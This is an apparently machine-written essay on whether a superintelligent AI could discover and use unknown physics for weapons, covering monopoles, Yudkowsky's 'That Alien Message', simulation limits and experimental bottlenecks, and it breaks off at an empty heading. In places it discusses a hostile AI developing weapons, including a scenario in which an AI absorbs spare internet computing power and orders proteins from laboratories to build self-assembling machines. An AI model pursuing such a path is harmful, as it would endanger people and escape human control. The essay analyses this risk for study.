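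Physicists sometimes find hints of new physics at lower energies. Isidori and colleagues describe a famous example, a disagreement of about 2.5 parts in a billion between the measured and predicted magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. Most of the disagreement disappeared when theorists revised the prediction in 2025. If it had been real, it would have been a major discovery, but nobody could have built a weapon from an effect that small.

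### Haven't physicists said this before?

In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson said that the great underlying principles of physics had probably been firmly established. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the following year, and relativity and quantum mechanics came soon after. Anyone who claims today that the important laws are known has to explain why that claim is more reliable than Michelson's was.

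New theories have mostly overturned old ones in conditions nobody had tested. Relativity departs from Newton's mechanics at high speeds and in strong gravity, and quantum mechanics departs from it inside atoms. Newton's laws still work for bridges. Carroll adds that nothing in Newton's theory of gravity indicated where it would fail. It could have failed for strong gravity, very weak gravity or antimatter, and only experiments could show which. An effective field theory, by contrast, comes with an estimate of the energies at which it will stop working.

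But radioactivity is harder to reconcile with Carroll's argument. In 1896 Henri Becquerel left a uranium salt on a wrapped photographic plate in a drawer, and the plate darkened. He needed no extreme conditions, and the energy that darkened the plate came from atomic nuclei, which hold about a million times more energy per atom than chemical bonds. Physicists in 1894 could have sincerely said that they had tested their laws thoroughly on ordinary materials.

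Unlike today's physicists, those working before the discovery of radioactivity had no theory of what ordinary matter was. They couldn't explain why each element gives off light of particular colours, or how the Sun had shone for as long as geologists needed. Radioactivity was in one of these gaps in their knowledge. Today's physicists have equally large gaps in their knowledge of the sky, but they know of nothing comparable in the laboratory that seems to need a new force. This is a good reason to think our situation is different, though it is not proof.

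Carroll also assumes quantum mechanics, relativity and locality (the principle that distant events do not directly influence each other), and any of these assumptions could be wrong. He acknowledges that a force might violate locality and depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain would produce it but a melon made of the same particles would not. Such a force would fit the blueprint story well, because its effects would appear only once someone had built the right arrangement. As far as Carroll knows, nobody has investigated this idea carefully, and he sees little reason to.

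*On the eve of the LHC* (2008) raises the more general objection that in LHC physics, the separation between known and unknown energy scales is not guaranteed by theory and rests only on the success of the Standard Model's predictions. In calculations, the mass of the Higgs boson is very sensitive to heavy unknown particles, so many theorists expected the LHC to find new particles that would keep it small. The LHC has not found them, and some theorists now look for explanations outside effective field theory. Physicists may therefore have misunderstood how very different energy scales are connected. But the failed prediction concerned the Higgs boson, and the same methods still work extremely well for atoms.

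### Magnetic monopoles

The most interesting exception to the rule about heavy particles is the magnetic monopole. If you cut a bar magnet in half, you get two shorter magnets, each with a north and a south pole. A monopole would be a particle with only one pole. Nobody has found one, but theorists have good reasons to take the idea seriously. *Magnetic monopoles* (Mitsou, 2026) explains that in 1931 Paul Dirac derived the condition *eg* = *n*/2, where *e* is the electron's charge, *g* is the monopole's magnetic charge and *n* is a whole number, in units that simplify the equation. The condition implies that if even one monopole exists, electric charge can come only in fixed steps, which is what we observe.

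Monopoles also follow from grand unified theories, which treat electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces as parts of a single force. These theories give a monopole a mass of at least about 10²⁴ eV, which is about two billionths of a gram, or roughly the mass of a human cell. With *L* at 10²⁴ eV, the usual rule gives an effect of 10⁻³⁶ on nuclear reactions.

In the early 1980s Curtis Callan and Valery Rubakov independently found that the effect could be far larger. In the core of such a monopole, quarks can turn into positrons and other light particles, so a proton that reached the core could decay. The core is only about 10⁻²⁹ centimetres across, but its size hardly affects how often protons reach it, because a charged particle can approach a monopole in a way that nothing pushes it away from the centre. *Proton stability in grand unified theories, in strings, and in branes* confirms that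 a high unification mass does not suppress the reaction, although its exact rate is hard to predict. The monopole is unchanged afterwards and can destroy another proton.

A monopole that destroys protons and neutrons would release far more energy from each one than fusion does. A proton's mass is equivalent to 938 MeV, while fusing deuterium and tritium releases about 3.5 MeV for each proton or neutron in the fuel. *Searches for magnetic monopoles and others stable massive particles* (2019) gives estimates of the reaction's cross-section, the effective size of the target, ranging from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ square centimetres. At the low end, allowing for the higher rate expected at low speeds, a monopole sitting in water would destroy about 20 million protons and neutrons a second, producing about 0.003 watts. Releasing the energy of a kilogram of TNT every second would then take about 1.5 billion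 monopoles, though far fewer would be enough if the higher estimates are right.

Nobody could make them. The LHC collides protons at about 10¹³ eV, a hundred billion times less energy than needed. Even with enough energy, the chance of colliding particles producing such a complicated object would be reduced by a further factor of about 10²³⁸, according to Mitsou. Very strong magnetic fields might avoid this reduction, but they would still have to supply the energy.

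The only practical source would be monopoles left over from the early universe, and physicists have looked for them in moon rocks, meteorites, seawater and iron ore. These searches imply that there is less than about one monopole in every 170 kilograms of material. MACRO, a large detector under an Italian mountain, found none, which means that no more than about two a year cross an area the size of a football pitch. In 1982 a detector at Stanford recorded one event that looked like a monopole, but later and larger experiments did not confirm it.

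The limits are far tighter for monopoles that destroy protons. The Sun would collect them, and the decaying protons inside it would produce neutrinos that Super-Kamiokande, a detector in Japan, could pick up, but it has found no such signal. For monopoles moving at a thousandth of the speed of light, with a cross-section of 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres, this result allows at most about one to cross the football pitch every 10 million years. *Search for non-relativistic Magnetic Monopoles with IceCube* (2014) reports that a search in Antarctic ice for the trail of light that decaying protons would leave also found nothing.

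So the rule about heavy particles does not exclude every useful effect, because it applies only to those that a process lacks the energy to make. Any monopoles left over from the early universe would have been made with energy from the Big Bang. The case against using them therefore depends on how rare they are. A superintelligence might find a better way to collect monopoles, but it could not change how many there are in the solar system. And the more effectively monopoles destroy protons, the easier they should be to detect, so it is harder to believe that a useful supply has gone unnoticed.

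### Faster-than-light travel and the Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox counts against faster-than-light travel, but how strongly depends on the assumptions behind the paradox. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) lists four: that we are not the only technological civilisation in the galaxy, that we are typical, that interstellar travel is not too difficult for slightly more advanced civilisations, and that they could colonise the galaxy fairly quickly. If all four were true, aliens should already be here. Faster-than-light travel would make the last two much easier to satisfy and would let visitors come from other galaxies too, so the absence of aliens would be more surprising if such travel were possible.

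Enrico Fermi seems to have had the difficulty of interstellar travel in mind when he asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermis Nor a Paradox* (2016) reports that Herbert York, who was at the lunch, remembered him questioning whether such travel was feasible rather than whether aliens exist.

The absence of alien visitors is weak evidence against faster-than-light travel if there may be no aliens to visit us. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) finds that, once we properly account for scientific uncertainty, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the observable universe. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of that. Then we had at least a 50 per cent chance of seeing no aliens even if faster-than-light travel is possible, so seeing none can at most halve the odds that it is possible. The success of relativity is much better evidence against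 faster-than-light travel.

The argument also provides very little evidence about weapons. Faster-than-light ships would spread and leave signs of themselves, but an effect that destroyed a city, or even everyone on one planet, might be invisible from the next star. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* rejects the kind of pessimism that takes the silence as evidence that civilisations find such weapons and die. If we may well be alone, we don't need extinctions to explain the silence.

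### Surprises under known laws

All of these arguments are weak when applied to emergent phenomena. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes and his colleagues in Leiden cooled mercury to about 4 kelvins and found that its electrical resistance vanished. Modern quantum mechanics, developed in the 1920s, provided the laws needed to explain this, but the explanation took another three decades. Lev Landau and Vitaly Ginzburg published a very successful description of superconductors in 1950, but, as Peskin points out, it did not explain why superconductivity happens. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained that in 1957 by showing how vibrations of the atoms can bind electrons into pairs.

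The yttrium ceramic of 1987 followed a discovery that surprised physicists even though they had this theory. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at around 30 kelvins in a ceramic containing copper and oxygen. Within a decade, related materials had raised the record at ordinary pressure to above 130 kelvins. Physicists still do not agree on why these materials superconduct, although hardly anyone thinks the answer involves a new particle or force.

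The physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" explains why we should expect such surprises. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone who knows those laws can use them to reconstruct the world. One of his examples was ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule that turns itself inside out billions of times a second. The two forms are equivalent under the laws, and the molecule does not settle into either. A sugar molecule obeys the same laws, but it is so much larger that it stays in one form practically forever. Nobody who had studied only the laws and the smallest molecules would think to ask why living things make one form of sugar and not its mirror image.

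Carroll's and Anderson's claims are compatible. In *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* (2000), the philosopher Elena Castellani describes a view of physics in which the world consists of partly independent layers, each with its own laws. On this view, a chemist can ignore undiscovered heavy particles, and a particle physicist cannot expect to learn from the Standard Model which ceramics superconduct.

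An enormous amount is left to explore. Choosing four elements out of 80 gives about 1.6 million combinations. Varying the proportions of each combination in steps of 10 per cent gives over 130 million recipes, and the ingredients of each can be heated, squeezed or layered in different ways. Stephen Wolfram argues in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* that most of today's technology restricts natural systems to behaviour we can easily predict, although they are capable of much more. His larger theory of physics is controversial, but this argument does not depend on it.

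People have also found uses for emergent effects much more recently than for new particles. In 1988 two groups found that the resistance of very thin magnetic layers changes greatly in a magnetic field, and less than ten years later computer hard disks were using this effect to read data. Nuclear fission, discovered in 1938, was also an unexpected collective behaviour of already known particles.

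The discovery of fission is weak evidence that another equally energetic surprise remains, because undiscovered emergent effects are much more likely in materials than in nuclei. Atoms can be combined into materials in practically endless ways, whereas physicists know of only a few thousand kinds of nuclei and have studied most of those that last long enough to collect. New materials could conduct, sense, compute or react in ways that would astonish an expert, but they cannot release more energy than their atoms and bonds contain. The bonds hold only a few electronvolts per atom, and nuclei hold about a million times more.

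The first step of the argument, that usable unknown physics remains, is most secure for the emergent meaning of "new physics", because known laws almost certainly permit useful effects that nobody has observed. A usable new particle or force cannot be ruled out, but it would have to be consistent with collider results, searches for rare relics and the success of the known laws in ordinary matter. New devices built from known effects do not need any unknown physics.

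## How much could be worked out from the data we already have?

An AI that could find an unknown effect in existing data would not need a laboratory to discover it. Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is the best-known argument that existing data contain far more than people have learned from them.

The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and about one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars around the galaxy start becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, one star each second. Astronomers record the changes as a string of ones and zeros, which is 4,194,304 digits long when the changes stop about a month and a half later. The string forms a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, like a digital picture, with 32 bits for each cell.

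After years of work, scientists are left with two theories. The grid is either a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. Nobody can tell which theory is right until a second grid arrives ten years later. It matches what small movements of the five-dimensional objects would produce, and it looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The physicists make major revisions to their equations after a third grid shows how the movements are changing. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expect.

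The grids are frames of something like a video, and the aliens sending them think extremely slowly and are not very bright. People on Earth eventually learn to communicate with them, persuade them to provide internet access, and get one of them to mix proteins that assemble into tiny machines. Half a billion years pass on Earth between the start of the conversation and this point, but only three days pass for the aliens.

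The humans in the story stand for a superintelligence, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky's point is about data efficiency, or how much a reasoner can correctly conclude from a given amount of observation. He thinks even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, and might guess it from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

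### How much information is in a picture?

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limits what anyone can learn, but he thinks people greatly overestimate how tight that limit is. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Ten bits could therefore pick out one theory from about a thousand equally likely ones, and 20 bits one from about a million.

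By this measure, even one picture contains a lot of data. The equations of general relativity and definitions of their symbols could fit on a page. A page of 3,000 characters takes up about 24,000 bits, whereas an uncompressed picture of 640 by 480 pixels takes up about 7.4 million. The amount of data clearly wouldn't stop a superintelligence from identifying the theory.

Yudkowsky's ideal of perfect efficiency is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every theory a computer program could express. It starts by giving shorter programs more weight, then adjusts the weights as data come in. No real machine could run it, because there are infinitely many programs. Yudkowsky uses it as an upper limit and would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come remotely close to it.

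However, most of the bits in a picture of an apple describe the apple's colour, the lighting and the leaves in the background. Yudkowsky himself notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The computational physicist titotal, who disputes the apple claim, gives the example of a photograph taken in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on, where a 400-megapixel camera would reveal hardly more than an old Game Boy camera. So the size of the file only sets a maximum on what we can learn from it. How much we can learn about gravity depends on whether different theories of gravity would have produced noticeably different pictures.

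### Listing a theory and believing it

Bayes' rule makes this precise. It says how much data should change the odds between two theories, A and B:

*P*(A | data) / *P*(B | data) = [*P*(A) / *P*(B)] × [*P*(data | A) / *P*(data | B)]

The left side is the odds after seeing the data. The first bracket on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each theory made the data. If A made the data ten times as probable as B did, the odds in favour of A increase tenfold. If both theories made the data equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A more intelligent reasoner can calculate the ratio more accurately, but will still get 1 if that is the correct answer.

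A webcam video of a falling apple is almost exactly as likely under Newton's theory as under Einstein's. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's results by less than one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is less than a nanometre, while each pixel of a typical webcam picture would cover about a millimetre. The observer also wouldn't know the exact strength of gravity in advance, and so would mistake even a visible difference of this kind for slightly stronger or weaker gravity. If the odds were 100 to 1 in favour of Newton before the apple fell, they would still be 100 to 1 after three frames or a thousand.

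Very weak evidence can add up, and a superintelligence would probably be much better than people at using it. One observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.001 barely changes the odds, but 10,000 independent ones would multiply them by about 22,000. This works only if the errors are independent. For example, if a camera lens distorts every frame in the same way, taking more frames does not remove the distortion.

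A reasoner could also start with odds that favour general relativity. The theory looks complicated to most people, but a mind that had long studied curved geometry might find it as simple as Newton's. But for someone who has seen only a falling apple, the simplest adequate theory is that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate. If the reasoner still favours general relativity, that preference comes from its starting assumptions and not from the three frames.

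Yudkowsky's wording is more cautious than many of his readers noticed. He says that the superintelligence would be directly considering general relativity, though perhaps favouring it less than Newton's theory. This is plausible if it explores a huge range of mathematics, because it would then think of general relativity along with a great many false theories. titotal takes the passage to mean that the superintelligence would have good grounds for both theories, and replies that a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations of gravity without having deduced them.

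The difference matters for weapons because a device that depends on one theory from a long list of equally likely ones will probably fail. The list would still help in choosing experiments. If each experiment could rule out half the remaining theories, ten would be enough to choose among a thousand. A superintelligence that had thought of the right theory early might need far fewer experiments than people do, though it would still need some.

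### Two apples and a breeze

titotal tests the claim by asking whether a webcam could detect the attraction between two apples. Newton's formula for the force is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *G* is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, it gives

*F* = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing the force by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because he did not divide by the mass. At the correct acceleration, each apple would move a little over a nanometre in ten seconds, about a dozen times the width of a hydrogen atom. The apples would take about 30 hours to meet if they were alone in empty space, compared with his estimate of five days.

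The mistake does not affect his conclusion. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons of force, which is about seven billion times stronger than the gravitational attraction between the two apples. Averaging over many videos might not help, because the two apples change how air flows around them, and this could push them slightly together every time.

Two apples falling side by side also look like evidence against Newton's theory, because they accelerate towards the ground at the same rate and show no sign of attracting each other. To explain this with Newton's theory, the observer has to suppose that there is an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than an apple, with its centre millions of metres away. Without other knowledge, it would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything or that apples just accelerate downwards. The observer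 also could not tell how gravity weakens with distance, because its strength changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall.

One of titotal's rival explanations, that the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship, gives Yudkowsky's argument some support. Zahavy describes how Einstein realized in 1907 that acceleration mimics gravity, which led him to general relativity. Seeing apples fall at the same rate could suggest this idea to a very capable mind, but it could not show that the idea holds precisely enough to be a good foundation for a theory. By Einstein's time, experimenters had shown that gravity accelerates different materials equally to about one part in a billion.

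At the end of his essay, titotal reveals that his two example pictures, of an apple and of grass, were computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a superintelligence that confidently deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about where they came from.

### What Cavendish's apparatus did

In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between lead balls in a laboratory. He hung a horizontal rod with a small ball at each end from a thin wire, and placed a much larger ball near each small one. The attraction turned the rod slightly, twisting the wire until its resistance balanced the pull. He worked out how strongly the wire resisted by timing the rod's swings back and forth.

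The design solved several problems that the webcam cannot. The wire supported the rod and balls, so the Earth's far stronger pull did not hide the sideways force. Each large ball weighed about 160 kilograms, which made the force tens of thousands of times stronger than the force between two apples. Cavendish enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts and read it through telescopes from outside so that his body heat would not stir the air. He could also move the large balls to the other side of the small ones. If the rod then turned the other way, the large balls must have caused it, because a steady draught or a crooked wire would have pushed the rod the same way both times.

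Moving the balls should turn the rod if masses attract each other and leave it still if they do not. Because these predictions are so different, the result gives a very large likelihood ratio, and a person of ordinary ability can draw the right conclusion. Cavendish used his intelligence mostly to design an experiment that would give a clear answer.

General relativity needed similarly delicate measurements. titotal says that Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions by 38 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), roughly Urbain Le Verrier's 1859 estimate. The modern figure is about 43, as Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) states. Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times a century, so the discrepancy is only about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit.

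Even this measurement did not point clearly to a new theory. Le Verrier had helped discover Neptune by calculating where an unseen planet must be to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit. So he and others proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but astronomers searched for it and did not find it. Einstein's theory predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian estimate, which an extra planet would not explain. In 1919, Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and measured about that amount of bending.

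### Starting with all of published science

As titotal says, a real AI would have more to work from than three frames of a video. It could read the results of Cavendish's experiment, centuries of astronomical tables and the records of modern colliders. The people in Yudkowsky's story also have experimental results to work from. Before they take over, they read a handful of the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens did.

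BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2?* reports that in 2009 a program at Cornell University learned laws of motion from a swinging pendulum. It suggests that a program would need data on objects obeying special relativity to find *E* = *mc*². A pendulum would be no use, because it moves far too slowly for relativity to matter. But Einstein found the equation in 1905 without such data. He combined the laws of electromagnetism, which rested on decades of experiments with magnets and currents, with the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion.

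The history of general relativity shows how much a better reasoner might gain from existing data. Zahavy points out that Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly for Newton's theory, so the data had not put the theory in crisis. Einstein was more troubled by a conflict between ideas, since Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance while electromagnetism worked through fields. In 1912 and 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations did not reproduce Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein published the correct equations in November 1915, more than two years later.

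Zahavy doubts that language models can invent such theories, but accepts that one could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. A superintelligence would presumably have avoided the mistake that Einstein and Grossmann made. It might also have found the theory about 25 years earlier, because most of the evidence and mathematics Einstein used existed by about 1890. That would have been impressive, but much less so than deducing the theory from a falling apple.

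Theorists have also predicted new particles. In 1928, Paul Dirac wrote an equation for the electron that combined quantum mechanics with special relativity, but it had extra solutions that seemed to make no sense. He first hoped they described protons. By 1931 he had concluded that they implied a new particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge, now called the positron. Carl Anderson found one in 1932. Peter Higgs and others published the theory behind the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists at CERN found the particle in 2012.

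This list of successes leaves out the failures. In 1974 theorists proposed an elegant grand unified theory that predicted how quickly protons should decay, and experimenters ruled it out in the 1980s. The theory of the Higgs boson did not predict the particle's mass, so physicists had to search a wide range of masses, and some of them had serious rival theories without a Higgs boson. A superintelligence would make fewer mathematical mistakes, but the unified theory failed because protons do not decay as fast as it predicted, and nobody could have discovered that by checking the mathematics.

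### Old data that can still decide

A theory does not always need new data. Science 2.0 says that explaining a known result carries different weight from predicting a new one. This distinction is useful because people can adjust a theory until it fits what they already know, but under Bayes' rule, evidence has the same weight whether it came before or after the theory. General relativity gave the right figure for the shift in Mercury's orbit without being adjusted to fit, so the old measurements were strong evidence for the theory before anyone photographed the 1919 eclipse.

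An AI could therefore learn a lot from published results that nobody has explained. Suppose it worked out a theory of the copper-oxide superconductors that gave the right transition temperature for hundreds of known compounds without being adjusted for each one. Physicists would have good reason to believe the theory, and they could use it to look for better materials. To check that the theory didn't just fit the data used to develop it, the AI could develop it on half of the compounds and test it on the rest. The scientists in Yudkowsky's story do something similar when they show students the first 32 rows of a grid and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

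Some compounds already on sale probably also have surprising properties that nobody has noticed. Chemists had known about magnesium diboride since the 1950s, and suppliers sold it. In 2001, researchers in Japan announced that it becomes a superconductor at 39 kelvins, far above the previous record for a simple metallic compound. Theorists soon explained this with existing methods. An AI that had run the same calculations on every compound in the suppliers' catalogues might well have found it years earlier.

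This is a good reason to take the second step of the argument seriously for emergent phenomena. An AI has much less to work with when looking for new fundamental laws, because the known laws already agree with almost every laboratory measurement. A new theory can easily match those measurements too and still be wrong.

Quantum gravity is a current example. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes an 83-page preprint that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran wrote with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The preprint proposes a theory of gravity in empty space that gives finite answers where calculations normally produce infinities, and that reduces to Einstein's equations at low energies. Reactions were mixed. One physicist pointed out problems the AI had introduced, and another critic called the work a publicity stunt. Even if the mathematics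 is perfect, agreement with Einstein's equations can't show that the theory is correct, because every serious candidate agrees with them too.

Some rival theories can also never be separated by data. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which light waves were supposed to travel. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter, which would hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity later did without the ether, but it predicts the same results as Lorentz's finished theory for every experiment, so an engineer could use either to build the same machine. An AI designing a weapon could ignore such disagreements, but it would have a problem with theories that agree on all past experiments and disagree about what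 the weapon will do.

### Do the laws fit on a postcard?

Some defenders of Yudkowsky's view make a stronger claim. They argue that our best laws of physics fit on a postcard, so once we know them, we need experiments only to save ourselves the computation. On this view, a superintelligence with enough computing power could simulate any material or machine and get it right the first time.

This claim applies to emergent phenomena and devices. A simulation contains only the laws that someone has put into it, so no simulation of the known laws could reveal a new fundamental force. The postcard also leaves out about two dozen numbers in the Standard Model, such as the masses of particles, that physicists have had to measure. The laws also don't specify which impurities are in a piece of steel, or what a dog is.

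For a piece of matter whose composition we know, however, the claim is correct in principle, but the computation grows very quickly with the number of particles. In quantum mechanics, a particle with only two possible states, such as an electron whose spin can point up or down, can be in a combination of both, and describing the combination takes two numbers. Two such particles have four joint states (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), and a general description needs a number for each. Three particles need eight numbers, and *n* particles need 2ⁿ.

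| Particles | Numbers needed | Memory at 16 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 17 gigabytes, as in a good laptop |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 18 petabytes, more than most supercomputers have |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | impossible |

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If a computer could store one number on each of them, it would still need about 20 billion times more storage to hold the full quantum state of only 300 particles, and a grain of table salt has about 10¹⁸ atoms. Superintelligence would not shorten this list of numbers. A physicist can learn how 10¹⁸ atoms behave together without storing those numbers, by cooling a real sample and measuring its resistance.

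A quantum computer would avoid the storage problem because 300 qubits, its basic units, can themselves be in the same kind of combined state. Richard Feynman suggested simulating physics this way in the early 1980s. Such a computer would make many calculations possible that are hopeless today, but the user can read out only the results of measurements, not all 2³⁰⁰ numbers. Finding the state that a cold material settles into can be extremely hard even for a quantum computer.

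### Approximations

Physicists rarely need an exact description. In the 1960s Walter Kohn and his colleagues developed density functional theory, which replaces the full quantum description of the electrons with their density at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. In principle, the method gives a material's lowest possible energy exactly, but part of the formula is unknown, so physicists use approximations. These work well enough that researchers routinely use them to calculate the properties of thousands of materials.

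Such calculations have led to discoveries. In 2017 theorists calculated that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen would superconduct near room temperature under enormous pressure. Within two years, experimenters had made it and found superconductivity at about 250 kelvins, or −23 °C. By contrast, the copper-oxide superconductors, which work at lower temperatures, came as a surprise. The first of them was developed from lanthanum copper oxide, which is an insulator. The standard approximations wrongly predict that it is a metal, because its electrons affect each other so strongly.

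Approximations therefore tend to be least reliable where the behaviour of many particles is most surprising. A superintelligence would probably find better ones, though nobody knows how much better. But if an exact calculation is impossible, it would have to check them against measurements.

### Calculations that have no shortcut

The 2ⁿ problem is about how much a computer has to store. Another problem, which Wolfram calls computational irreducibility in *Can AI Solve Science?*, is about how many steps it has to take. A formula gives a simple pendulum's position after a thousand swings without anyone calculating the first 999. Wolfram argues that many systems have no such formula, so the only way to learn what they will do is to work through every step.

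His favourite examples are cellular automata, like the one in Yudkowsky's story. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its colour in the next row depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. In the early 1980s Wolfram ran every rule of this kind on a computer. He expected simple behaviour, but found that one of them, rule 30, produces a pattern that looks random. The rule takes a minute to learn, but nobody has found a shortcut for working out the colours a million rows down.

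Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts. He trained one with about 800,000 adjustable parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then gave it the first part of a new pattern to continue. It did well where the pattern was simple. Elsewhere it was often roughly right but got the details wrong, and its errors grew from row to row. The network was tiny compared with today's leading models, so the result is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. If Wolfram is right about how common irreducibility is, it would limit any predictor, but he bases that claim on a general principle he has proposed, not on a proof.

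Wolfram concludes that AI will never completely solve science, but this would be little protection against a weapon. He also says that every irreducible system has infinitely many aspects that people can predict with limited effort. The designers of the first nuclear weapons could not predict the path of each neutron, but they only needed to know how many further fissions each fission would cause on average. A new weapon would only need to be predictable in a few respects, such as how much energy it releases and when. Irreducibility does make the search for such a weapon harder, since there may be no general way to tell which of millions of materials will do something useful without calculating their properties or testing them one by one.

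Machine learning is often another way to avoid long calculations. Kohli (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, describes two of the company's systems, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of folded proteins, and GNoME, which predicts which crystals are stable. AlphaFold learned from known proteins how the sequence of a protein's building blocks is related to its final shape, so it doesn't have to follow each atom as the protein folds. Its predictions are often about as good as measurements.

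Learned predictors like this are the best argument against the idea that the 2ⁿ problem makes AI harmless. But AlphaFold learned mainly from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined over about half a century. GNoME learned largely from calculated energies, so it shares the weaknesses of density functional theory. A predictor for an unobserved kind of effect would have no measured examples to learn from, and it could learn from calculations only if their approximations already captured the effect.

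## How far do experiments limit the speed of discovery?

If nobody can calculate what a new material will do, someone has to make it and measure it. In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that this is enough to rule out a sudden leap in technology. He imagines people recognising the first smarter-than-human AI in 2045, and expects "not much" to happen the next day.

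Kelly was replying to a scenario from Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute. In the scenario, an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours and learns to design artificial proteins in a few more. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later it has a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly objects that this confuses intelligence with work. He says that no AI could find out how cells age just by reading the scientific literature, or get from past fission experiments to a working fusion reactor in a day. Both would require many new experiments, and those on living things can take months or years.

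AlphaFold has made the protein part of the scenario seem less far-fetched than it did in 2008, but it relies on decades of laboratory measurements, which fits Kelly's view that knowledge comes from experiments.

Kelly's argument shows that an AI's discoveries would not all arrive on the first day, but it does not support his conclusion that readers can relax. He accepts that AI would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask, and an AI that needed two years of experiments to develop a weapon would still be very dangerous. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, another post on his blog, lists data, experience and creativity as mattering besides intelligence. A superintelligence would be creative by definition, so only the lack of data and experience would hold it back.

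### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects much more from AI than Kelly does but worries about some of the same obstacles. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks how much the extra intelligence would achieve. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he thinks intelligence will often be like the pilots. He lists five things that could limit its usefulness:

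- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and hardware take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even an extremely powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- People impose constraints, such as laws, clinical trials and their own reluctance to change.
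- The laws of physics forbid some things altogether.

Amodei's example of a field that lacks data is particle physics, where physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner.

Some of these limits would matter less for developing a weapon. A hostile AI or a ruthless government would not wait for ethical approval, so the human constraints would be weaker. The shortage of collider data would also be less of a problem than it is for physicists, because undiscovered heavy particles have almost no effect on anything people can build. Slow materials, missing measurements and chaotic behaviour would still be obstacles.

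Amodei thinks intelligence can loosen many of these limits over time, for example through new ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now need live animals to learn. He predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. One of his reasons is that people could have made many important discoveries earlier. He says biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

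Slow thinking caused only part of that delay. Biologists noticed the unusual DNA sequences in 1987, but experimenters showed that bacteria use them to fight viruses only in 2007. A superintelligence might have guessed their purpose much sooner, but it would still have needed to test the guess. Amodei is very sceptical that biology could advance by a century in one year, because experiments and new equipment take a certain number of attempts that logic can't replace.

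### Limits outside the machine

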